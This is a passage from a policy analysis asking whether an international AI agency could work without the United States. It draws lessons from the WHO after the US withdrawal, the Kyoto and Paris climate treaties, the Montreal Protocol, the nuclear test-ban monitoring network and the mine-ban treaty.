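It is unclear how much of the Chinese money has arrived. 林, in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (2026), an October article on a Taiwanese news site, reported still no record of any payment 17 months after the pledge. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) notes that China now pays the largest dues but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025. The most dependable help was the rise in dues, which members had started to plan three years before Trump's order. A new AI agency that relied on voluntary gifts would have no such protection if a large donor left.

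### What continued and what got worse

WHO still performs all its main functions, but it does less in some of them. The table draws on WHO's results for 2024–25, Sassmannshausen's figures, the decision count in EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, and KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time*.

| Work | What continued | What got worse |
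|---|---|---|
| Standards | 13 resolutions and more than 20 decisions at the 2026 Assembly | WHO stopped leading some clinical trials |
| Disease surveillance | WHO assessed 5.4 million signals of possible health threats in 2024–25 and verified about 693 | 66 per cent of countries reported disruptions |
| Laboratory networks | A network for sequencing pathogens grew to 309 partners in 101 countries | Countries got less laboratory support |
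| Emergency response | WHO responded to 66 emergencies in 2024–25 | Fewer field deployments; under $20 million in a contingency fund meant to hold $100 million |
| US data and expertise | American health officials still work with national governments | No formal coordination with WHO |

The results are WHO's assessment of its own work, and half of the period came before the American announcement. The pattern is still plausible, because writing a standard takes a committee of experts and a vote, while finding an outbreak takes trained people in hundreds of districts. WHO met six of its seven targets for preparing countries for emergencies, but only three of its eight for detecting and responding to them.

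The Democratic Republic of the Congo had two Ebola outbreaks after the United States announced its withdrawal. WHO and its partners contained the first, in late 2025, within six weeks. They sent 112 experts and other responders and vaccinated more than 47,000 people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also took part.

The second outbreak went much worse. In an early count, the CDC listed only 10 confirmed cases in Congo but 336 suspected cases, including 88 deaths, so the virus had probably been spreading for some time before anyone noticed. It also reached Uganda. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May 2026. Congolese medical workers, whose country has faced 17 Ebola outbreaks in 50 years, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this time they lacked the capacity to control the outbreak.

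The US withdrawal from WHO was only part of the problem. The outbreak began in Ituri, a province with poor roads and armed conflict. The United States had also closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, which it could have done without leaving WHO. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that community health workers lost their jobs and stocks of protective equipment ran down because of the closure.

The loss of contact between American and WHO scientists is easier to trace to the withdrawal. The Trump administration barred its officials from coordinating with WHO, though they could still work with other UN agencies, such as UNICEF and the World Food Programme. According to Health Policy Watch's *US Support for Ebola Response is Unclear Amid Opaque Funds Disbursement*, American officials in Congo sometimes ignored their WHO counterparts in meetings. Chikwe Ihekweazu, who heads WHO's emergency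 work, said that American scientists used to be "part and parcel of any response".

The administration points out that it was paying for up to 50 treatment clinics and had about 130 CDC staff in Uganda and Congo, Axios reported in *Ebola outbreak raises alarms about Trump's global health moves* (2026). That is a substantial contribution, but it also means that American experts were working on the same outbreak as WHO and could not formally share what they learned. Other members can replace some of the money, but they cannot order the CDC to answer WHO's questions. Tedros made a similar point when he said of the unpaid dues, "To be honest, it's not about the money" (Dawn, *Departing US still owes money, says WHO chief*).

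### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a treaty on preparing for pandemics on 20 May 2025, four months after Trump ordered American negotiators to leave the talks. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, 11 abstained and none voted against. The American seat at the Assembly was empty. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., sent a video calling WHO "mired in bureaucratic bloat" and inviting other countries to join the United States in "new institutions", according to Health Policy Watch's *US Absence Casts Shadow Over ‘Historic’ World Health Assembly*.

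The treaty centres on an exchange. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, drug companies that use this material would sign contracts with WHO. In a pandemic, they would aim to make available to WHO 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce, at least half of that as a donation. Poorer countries want this commitment because many of them waited a long time for Covid-19 vaccines.

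The treaty is not yet in force. Members left the details of the exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and no country can sign the treaty until the Assembly adopts the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, reports that members reaffirmed their aim to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly.

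Ramakrishnan, in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), reports that the September round of talks on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) ended without consensus on which laboratories and genetic databases should take part, or on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Developed and developing countries had argued over PABS long before the United States left, so its absence is not the main cause of the delay. American membership might even have made agreement harder, since the US government has its own objections.

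Those objections have since come up elsewhere. The World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026) reports that the United States blocked a declaration at the UN that autumn, and that the CDC's director cited the dispute over pathogen sharing and drug patents among the reasons. The outlet is openly partisan, but if its account is right, the United States has left the WHO and is also obstructing related work at the UN.

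### How far the comparison with AI goes

The functions that WHO has maintained best since the US withdrawal are ones an AI agency could perform without the United States. Member states could agree on how to test models, pool incident reports and publish risk assessments. They would also avoid the financial shock that WHO suffered when the United States left. But WHO had by then received more than 75 years of American money, staff and science. A new agency would have to build its expertise from scratch, and many of the people it would want to hire work for American companies.

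The comparison between WHO and an AI agency is weakest on where the danger comes from. A new virus can appear in almost any country, and Congo can send WHO an Ebola sample without US approval. The United States has excellent laboratories but does not hold most of the world's pathogens, so its exit left a gap in a worldwide system. It does have most of the frontier AI developers and most of the computing power they need, so an AI agency without it would be missing most of what it was set up to examine.

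Outbreaks are also harder to hide than dangerous behaviour by an AI model during training, which may leave no trace outside the company. Patients go to hospitals, relatives talk and local newspapers report cases, so WHO can pick up signs of an outbreak even when a country would rather not report it.

The contracts in the pandemic treaty may be the most useful part for an AI agency to copy, because they would bind companies directly. An American vaccine maker could sign one even though its government rejects the treaty, and would have a reason to because it needs virus samples. WHO already runs a similar system for pandemic influenza, though companies joined it while the United States was still a member. American AI developers have no comparable need for material from abroad. They do want foreign customers, so an AI agency's members would probably have to offer access to their markets in return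 for signing.

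## Climate treaties without the largest economy

The United States was the world's largest emitter of greenhouse gases in 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on emissions. The United States never joined, but the protocol still took effect. Kyoto is a closer precedent for an AI agency than the WHO, because the missing country produced a large share of what the treaty was meant to limit.

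### How Kyoto took effect

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries accepted individual targets that together would bring their emissions to at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. A few months before the protocol was adopted, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty on such terms. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001.

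The protocol had two conditions for entry into force, which the United Nations quotes in its legal history of the treaty. At least 55 countries had to ratify, and they had to include industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent. The other industrialised countries had the remaining 64 per cent, which left a margin of less than nine percentage points. Russia, with 17 per cent, could therefore block the treaty alone. When Australia, with 2 per cent, also refused to ratify, Japan, with 8.5 per cent, could block it too.

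Both countries used their position to win concessions. At talks in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001, negotiators let Japan count a generous amount of the carbon absorbed by its forests towards its target and nearly doubled Russia's forest allowance. Japan ratified in 2002. Russia waited until the European Union had agreed, in May 2004, to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and ratified that November. The protocol took effect 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

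The 55 per cent rule allowed the treaty to take effect without the United States, but once the United States had left, Russia had a veto. Russia had little to lose by joining, because its emissions only had to not exceed their 1990 level, and they had fallen far below that when Soviet industry collapsed.

### What the parties achieved

Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen checked the final accounts in 2016 and found that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met their targets. Nine of them emitted more than their limit and had to buy credits from abroad. Together, the 36 emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their targets allowed. About 2.2 billion tonnes of that came from the economic collapse in the former Soviet bloc, so the perfect record is a poor measure of how much the treaty changed.

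Some cuts also moved emissions elsewhere, which economists call leakage. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that Kyoto targets had reduced countries' domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but had not reduced the emissions from producing what they consumed, because they imported more. Worldwide, emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, or by about half in total, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Most of the growth was in countries without targets, above all China, and American membership would not have changed that.

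Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that buying enough credits to comply would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars, and announced that Canada would leave the Kyoto Protocol. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended, so Canada never legally breached its target.

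The economist Scott Barrett had described this weakness in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000). A country has to comply only with treaties it belongs to, so penalties for breaking the rules are useless if it can leave without consequences. He thought Kyoto's negotiators had concentrated on targets and timetables and given little thought to what would keep countries in. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for its second period, from 2013 to 2020.

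### The American exits from Paris

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires much less of its members. Each country writes its own pledge and updates it every five years, and there is no penalty for missing it. The agreement also had a 55 per cent rule for entry into force, but the percentage was of the whole world's emissions. The United States produced about 18 per cent and China about 20, so neither could block the agreement alone. It took effect within a year, on 4 November 2016.

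President Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020. World Nuclear News' *USA formally withdraws from Paris Agreement* explains that members could not give notice in their first three years and then had to wait another year. The United States rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. The second withdrawal took only a year from notification because the three-year period had already passed. The United Nations notice *United States of America* (2025) dates that notification to 27 January 2025.

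The United States is also leaving the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, and its membership will end a year later, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2026). This exit could last longer than those from Paris. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), so a later president would have to rejoin both. American lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

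The convention's secretariat can probably cope with losing US funding. Washington typically paid 22 per cent of its budget, which was $96.5 million for 2024–25, according to The Wire's *Trump Withdraws From Paris Climate Deal Once Again*. That share comes to about $21 million over two years, which Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to cover. Other countries also kept attending the talks. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reported that 197 nations would be represented at that November's COP31 summit in Turkey, while the United States sent no delegation for the second year running.

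### Whether other countries weakened their pledges

The first American withdrawal did not lead to a general retreat from climate commitments. China, Japan and South Korea announced carbon neutrality targets in September and October 2020, just before it took effect. But that December Brazil made a new pledge that allowed more emissions than its old one.

*Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (UN Environment Programme, 2025) estimated that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C by 2100 if every country kept its pledges, down from 2.5–2.8°C a year earlier, but warned that the second American withdrawal would add about 0.1°C. In October 2026 the UN raised its estimate to 2.6°C. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports this as an increase of about 0.1°C, while Harlan's *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026) gives 0.3°C, probably because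 they compare it with different ends of the 2025 range. The UN attributed the rise to the American withdrawal and to revised figures for past emissions, not to weaker pledges elsewhere.

Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates national climate policies, removed the American targets from its warming estimates in 2025, which added 0.06–0.07°C. A year later, its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) left the projection based on countries' targets for 2030 and 2035 unchanged at 2.6°C. So the other countries, taken together, neither weakened their pledges noticeably nor strengthened them enough to make up for the loss of the American targets.

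About two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges, but even if fully delivered, these would cut emissions by only 11–15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Keeping warming to the lowest level still achievable would take a 45 per cent cut, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints part of the UN text. The American exit cannot be the main reason for that gap. Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has stalled for five years, and the United States was a member for most of that time. COP31 also produced few meaningful commitments. *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, blames rich countries and oil producers that took part in the talks.

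Governments' domestic policies are a better test than their promises. Climate Action Tracker reports that Canada and New Zealand, like the United States, have rolled back climate policies. But according to ABC News, every other large economy in the UN's top 20 cut its emissions in 2025 or slowed their growth. No one can know what these countries would have done if the United States had stayed, and some might have promised more. Still, there is little sign so far of the collapse that people feared in 2017 and again in 2025.

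### Barrett's model of who joins

Barrett had published a model of the underlying problem before Kyoto, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A later version, in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), needs only arithmetic. It assumes that all countries are alike. A country that acts, for instance by cutting emissions, bears a cost *c* and gives itself and every other country a benefit *b*, including countries that do nothing. Because *c* is larger than *b*, no country acts alone, even though all would be better off if all acted.

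Countries that sign a treaty decide together whether to act. Each country that acts pays *c* and gives every member a benefit of *b*. If *k* members act, each receives *kb*, so they act only if *kb* is at least *c*. If *c* is 10 and *b* is 3, a treaty needs at least four members to achieve anything, because three would each pay 10 to receive 9, while four would each receive 12.

| Members | Net gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | What a member would get by leaving |
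|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they do not act) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 27 |

Only a treaty with four members is stable. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop acting and the country that left loses its gain of 2. A fifth country has no reason to join, since its payoff would fall from 12 to 5. In a treaty with five or more members, any member can do better by leaving, because the rest will keep acting. The stable size is therefore *c*/*b* rounded up to a whole number, which here is 10/3 rounded up to four.

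The number of countries that would act does not depend on the total number of countries. In a world of 190, four would act, for a total gain of 2,240. If all 190 acted, the gain would be 106,400.

Large treaties are stable in this model only when they achieve little. If the benefit were 0.11 instead of 3, a treaty with 91 members would be stable, but even if all 190 countries acted, each would gain only 10.9, compared with 560 in the first example. The Paris Agreement, which includes nearly every country and has no penalties, looks much like such a treaty. Barrett (2000) also explains that governments may sensibly prefer a broad, shallow treaty because a demanding one would need punishments that its members would not want to carry out.

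Other economists have challenged this pessimism. In *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, Karp and Simon (2012) trace it to the cost and benefit formulas that earlier papers used, and show that stable coalitions can be large even when there is a lot to gain from cooperating. Finus and McGinty (2015) drop the assumption that all countries are alike, and find that differences between them can help cooperation.

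### One very large country

Size can help if the large country wants the treaty. Suppose one country is equivalent to four ordinary ones. Acting costs it 40 instead of 10 and gives each ordinary country 12 instead of 3. It also gains four times as much as an ordinary country from any action, because it has four times as much to protect. Its own action is worth 48 to it, more than the cost of 40, so it acts without any treaty. A country equivalent to three ordinary ones would gain 27 for a cost of 30, and would need one ordinary partner to make acting worthwhile.

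If the large country does not want the treaty, the others can still form their coalition of four, but the large country then benefits from their cuts without contributing. The coalition may also protect everyone less well than before, because when factories or customers move to the outsider, its extra emissions cancel part of each member's cut, so *b* falls. If *b* fell from 3 to 1.5, a treaty would need seven members instead of four before it was worth acting.

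A limit on training large AI models would probably suffer more from the absence of the United States than Kyoto did. The country had 36 per cent of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's threshold, but it has 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If other countries held their own developers back, most of the danger would remain and customers would move to American products. Barrett's model applies much less to an agency's other work, because it covers only benefits that nobody can withhold. Members can keep test results and early warnings of software flaws to themselves, so a country that stays out would miss them.

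### Montreal's limits on trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. Unlike Kyoto, it bans members from trading these chemicals with non-members. A country that stayed out would lose export markets for them and, unless it made its own, the supply for its refrigerators and air conditioners.

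Limits on trade with outsiders can give countries a reason to join a treaty. If each outsider in the first example loses 1 in trade for every member, an outsider to a five-member treaty gets 15 minus 5, or 10. It would get only 8 by joining, so it stays out. With ten members, an outsider gets 20 but would get 23 by joining. The two options are equal at seven members. Beyond that point, each new member increases the advantage of joining, and the treaty can grow until it includes everyone.

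This leaves out what the members lose by restricting their own trade, which is why Barrett (2000) doubts that such threats are usually credible. Members of the Montreal Protocol had a particular motive to carry out their threats, because CFC production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. When Russia looked likely to break the rules in the 1990s, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and the hint worked.

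The Montreal Protocol also had advantages that few other treaties share. Barrett (1998) notes that the ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. Rich members paid poorer ones to comply. The chemicals were also easy to identify at a border, whereas making almost anything emits some greenhouse gases. In 2000, Barrett thought it virtually impossible to work out the emissions behind each traded product. The European Union has since begun charging for the emissions from making a few imports, such as steel and cement, so they can be worked out for at least some goods.

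The biggest difference between the Montreal Protocol and an AI agency without the United States is that the United States was one of the protocol's main supporters. The protocol's threat of lost trade worked on countries with smaller markets than its members had. American companies would notice if they lost customers in Europe or Asia, but the US government could respond with tariffs or withhold chips and models that the agency's members need.

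*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) models the effect of retaliation. In the model, joining is worthwhile for a country only if it expects more than half of the others to join, and for some combinations of costs and benefits it is never worthwhile. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. When a single player could impose the link between trade and contributions on the whole group, and the gains from trade were low, all 20 groups tried it but fewer than half succeeded. When the link took effect only if four of the five players voted for it, and those who voted for it had to contribute, three-quarters of the groups tried it and those groups succeeded.

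So trade measures work better when they start only after enough countries have committed themselves. But five students with identical payoffs cannot reproduce a dispute with a country as large as the United States. A better guide is the vote on a carbon charge for ships at the International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates shipping. The United States had no veto there, but it got a majority to postpone the decision for a year. In October 2025, it threatened countries that supported the charge with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Members then voted 57 to 49 for the delay, though many of them had approved the draft that April.

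### A threshold for AI computing power

A treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have joined protects the early members from acting alone. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice) shows that countries may accept such a rule, even though it limits their own choices, because it makes a worthwhile coalition possible. Barrett (1998), however, suspects that the rule usually helps countries to coordinate and does less to stop them from free-riding, because most treaties end up with more members than their minimum.

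The drafters of an AI treaty could copy Kyoto and require members to hold a minimum share of the world's AI computing power. A 55 per cent rule would give the United States a veto, since all other countries together have 28 per cent. China has about 10 points of that and the rest of the world 18. The table shows how much of the rest of the world's capacity would have to be in member states to meet lower thresholds.

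| Share of world AI computing power required | If China joins | If China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 25% | 83% of the rest | Impossible |
| 15% | 28% of the rest | 83% of the rest |
| 10% | Little or none | 56% of the rest |

Any threshold above 18 per cent would make China's participation necessary, as Russia's was for the Kyoto Protocol in 2004, and China could demand concessions for joining, as Russia did. At 15 per cent, the agency could start without China or the United States, but only if nearly every other country with large data centres joined.

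Kyoto's negotiators also chose to count only industrialised countries' emissions, which made the American share larger than it would have been in a worldwide count. An AI treaty could do the reverse by leaving out the country with the most computing power and requiring 55 per cent of the rest, or about 15 per cent of the world total. China would hold about 36 per cent of this smaller pool, by coincidence the same as the American share under Kyoto. The others could go ahead without China unless countries with more than about 2.6 per cent of world capacity in total also stayed out. The 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi might be enough to give the United Arab Emirates a veto.

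The year in which shares are measured matters more for AI capacity than it did for emissions. Kyoto used 1990 figures, so every government knew in advance whose ratification would be enough. AI capacity is changing so quickly, and the American share rising so steadily, that a threshold based on current shares could become impossible to meet during ratification. A fixed base year would avoid this, but its figures would be out of date after a few years.

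Slow ratification can defeat a treaty even if no large country refuses to join. The amendment that set Kyoto's targets for 2013–2020 needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, or 144 countries. It took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. A delay that long for an AI treaty would outlast several generations of models.

A low threshold for entry into force gets a treaty started, but it does not make burdensome duties worthwhile. Countries with 15 per cent of the world's computing power could share incident reports and inspect data centres on their own territory, and they would benefit whatever the United States did. But a ban on large training runs would hold back their own developers while developers with the other 85 per cent carried on. One treaty could contain both, with reporting and inspection starting at 15 per cent and the limits on training only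 when members hold a large majority of the world's computing power. The United States could then block the training limits by staying out, but it could not stop the agency from starting work.

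## Security institutions the United States never joined: the test-ban organisation, the mine ban and the International Criminal Court

The United States belongs to none of these three institutions but has treated them differently. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and helps pay for its monitoring network, although the Senate refused to ratify the treaty. It never signed the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines but followed much of it for years. It has imposed sanctions on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court.

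### Nine missing ratifications

The test-ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size, for any purpose. Talks in Geneva ended in August 1996 without the unanimity that the Conference on Disarmament required (Hall, *30 years later*, 2026), because India blocked the text. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by majority vote, and it opened for signature that September.

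The test-ban treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), from the Vienna body preparing for the treaty's entry into force, explains that these states took part in the 1996 talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. This requirement meant that no country would have to give up testing while another with a nuclear programme stayed outside the treaty. It also gave each of the 44 a veto, including India, which objected to the requirement.

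Thirty-five of the 44 states whose ratification the test-ban treaty needs to take effect have ratified it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Even if the United States ratified, any of the other eight could still keep the treaty from taking effect. Almost all other states have joined. By February 2026, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified, and Tonga has ratified since.

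Neither the IAEA's Statute nor the Kyoto Protocol required any particular country to ratify before it could take effect. An AI treaty that required ratification by every country with a frontier developer would give the United States the same veto it has over the test ban treaty's entry into force.

### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission by a separate resolution, so it could start work without waiting for ratifications. It is usually called the CTBTO, after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization it will become. The treaty requires its verification system to be ready on the day it takes effect, so the commission has to build and run the worldwide network beforehand. This "provisional operation" continues, and the commission's budgets from 1997 to 2025 came to about $3.1 billion.

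The network uses four kinds of sensor. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of stations it had certified by the end of that year:

| Technology | What it detects | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 155 | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |

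Fourteen of the 16 planned laboratories are certified too. Water carries sound so far that 11 hydroacoustic stations are enough for all the oceans.

The first three technologies detect the energy of an explosion. Analysts work out where and when it happened by comparing when the waves reach different stations. Only radioactive traces can prove that the explosion was nuclear. The rock around an underground test may trap all the particles, but xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, can seep out through cracks. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts have to use wind patterns to trace the gas back to a likely source.

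The stations send their data over a closed network to a data centre in Vienna, which processes it and distributes about 14 terabytes a year to the signatories. The signatories decide for themselves whether someone has tested a bomb.

Provisional operation depends heavily on the goodwill of the countries that host stations. Of the 89 hosts, 50 have signed agreements with the CTBTO on how it may run and maintain the equipment, and 42 of these agreements are in force. A government can also interrupt the data. DiNanno alleges in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO* that Russia shut down a station after a failed missile test in 2019 and that China frequently blocked data from its stations. In 2024 the main seismic stations supplied about 88 per cent of the data they should have, and the infrasound stations nearly 98 per cent. Most gaps probably have more ordinary causes, such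 as worn-out equipment.

### What the network recorded in North Korea

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests, and the network detected all of them.

| Test | Seismic magnitude | Radioactive gas |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Xenon in Canada about two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | None |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | Xenon in Japan 55 days later |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | None clearly linked to the test |
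| September 2016 | 5.1 | None clearly linked to the test |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | None clearly linked to the test |

North Korea's first nuclear test was the hardest to detect because its yield was less than a kilotonne and only a little over half the stations were working at the time. North Korea has never signed the treaty and hosts no stations, but it cannot stop seismic waves from crossing its borders, so the network can monitor even a country that refuses any cooperation.

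These were easy cases in one respect, because North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests. Xenon was clearly linked to only two of the six tests, so the evidence that the other four were nuclear would have been weaker if the government had denied them.

### The dispute over an event in 2020

On 6 February 2026 DiNanno, by then the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. China's ambassador in Vienna cited the reply as a rebuttal, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

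In a second, more careful statement on 17 February, the CTBTO said its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at about the time in question. They were far below the 500-tonne level, so it could not determine their cause from these data alone. In *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Liang (2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal with features of an explosion but warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

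DiNanno alleged that China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies which found that this could make an explosion in hard rock look 20 to 40 times smaller. A blast of 300 tonnes would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. The network can sometimes detect explosions below its official threshold, because analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions at the same site, but the comparison did not settle this case.

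Under the treaty, a member could respond to a suspected test by requesting an on-site inspection. If at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council agreed, a team could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, disturbed ground and aftershocks. Inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by nine more countries, including the United States, which made the accusation, and China, which it accused.

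The CTBTO practises inspections anyway. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes six weeks of mock inspections that autumn, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. Some participants played the inspectors and others the country under inspection. It was the first full exercise since 2014. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, told the newspaper Kommersant that the experts came from more than 60 countries, including Russia.

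The United States is pursuing ways to check for nuclear tests that don't depend on the test-ban treaty. In September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next month, Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (2026) that the Trump administration was pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. If China agreed, American officials might get some of the access that a treaty inspection would provide, but other countries would have to rely on what the two governments chose to tell them.

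### Who pays, and what Washington gets

The United States is only partly absent from the CTBTO. As a signatory, it sits on the Preparatory Commission, hosts stations and receives the data. DiNanno put its annual payment at $29 million, about a fifth of the budget, and noted that Congress allows the money to be spent only on the monitoring system. Its additional gifts include up to $25.5 million to rebuild a hydroacoustic station in the southern Indian Ocean, as described in CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States*, and the software on which the data centre is basing its new system for analysing waves.

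The United States has been unreliable in paying its dues. In 2007 it lost its vote because it owed $38 million, The Washington Times (2007) reported, but it kept receiving the data. At the end of 2025 it had again paid only part of that year's dues, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). By then the organisation had collected about 84 per cent of the year's dues, down from about 95 per cent a year earlier, leaving roughly $22 million unpaid. Other countries owed some of that, but the United States has by far the largest assessment of those that had paid in part. As of 23 August 2026, CTBTO records showed no American payment for that year. The payment may only be late, since Washington often pays international bodies late in the year.

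Signatories have frozen the test-ban organisation's 2026 budget at the 2025 level of $139.3 million, while much of its equipment is reaching the end of its life. The European Union said it was concerned about the freeze and urged countries in arrears to pay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

The United States has kept up its partial membership of the test-ban organisation for 30 years because the monitoring network is useful to it. The network supplements good American sensors with stations in places where the United States could not easily put its own, and China and Russia find it harder to dismiss data from an international body than data from the Pentagon. An AI agency would need to offer something similarly useful. This might be incident reports from many countries, or a registry showing where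 advanced chips end up, since Washington wants to know how they reach China. American officials could then exchange data with the agency without accepting its authority.

A group of countries could also copy the Preparatory Commission and set up an AI body by resolution. The body could compile public information, buy satellite images and train inspectors, leaving binding duties to a later treaty. But that treaty might never come. The CTBTO has been waiting since 1996 for the power to inspect, so an AI agency should probably carry out inspections on its members' own territory from the start.

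An AI agency would also learn less from remote monitoring than the test-ban organisation does. A nuclear explosion is itself the banned act, and the waves it produces can be detected in other countries. Heat from a data centre shows only that computers are running. Even with far better signals, the nuclear monitoring network could not establish what one small event in 2020 was without people on the ground.

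### Nuclear tests, landmines and the behaviour of outsiders

The test-ban treaty is not in force, but countries have largely followed it. India and Pakistan last tested in 1998, and North Korea last tested in 2017. In January 2026 the CTBTO marked the longest period without a nuclear test since 1945.

The treaty is hard to credit for American restraint, because the United States stopped testing in 1992, four years before it signed. By then it had conducted more than 1,000 tests and could study its warheads with computers and laboratory experiments. The treaty may have done more to make resuming tests embarrassing. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia also threatened to resume. In September 2026 Russia's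 foreign ministry said that an order by Trump to begin preparations directly threatened the moratorium, according to the Russian state outlet RT.

The mine-ban treaty shows more clearly how outsiders respond to a rule, because American policy has changed so often. After slower, consensus-based negotiations had produced only restrictions, Canada led talks in 1996 and 1997 with countries that wanted a complete ban. The United States asked for an exception for the mines defending South Korea and did not sign because the others refused. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 countries and took effect in March 1999 without the United States, Russia, China or India. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines.

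American policy then went back and forth:

- **1998:** President Clinton said the United States would join by 2006 if it found suitable alternatives to its mines.
- **2004:** President Bush dropped that goal but promised to give up mines that stay active indefinitely.
- **2014:** President Obama banned the use of anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula.
- **2020:** President Trump lifted that ban for mines that destroy or deactivate themselves.
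- **2022:** President Biden restored Obama's policy, but in November 2024 he approved sending mines to Ukraine.
- **2025:** The Pentagon reportedly cancelled Biden's policy in December.

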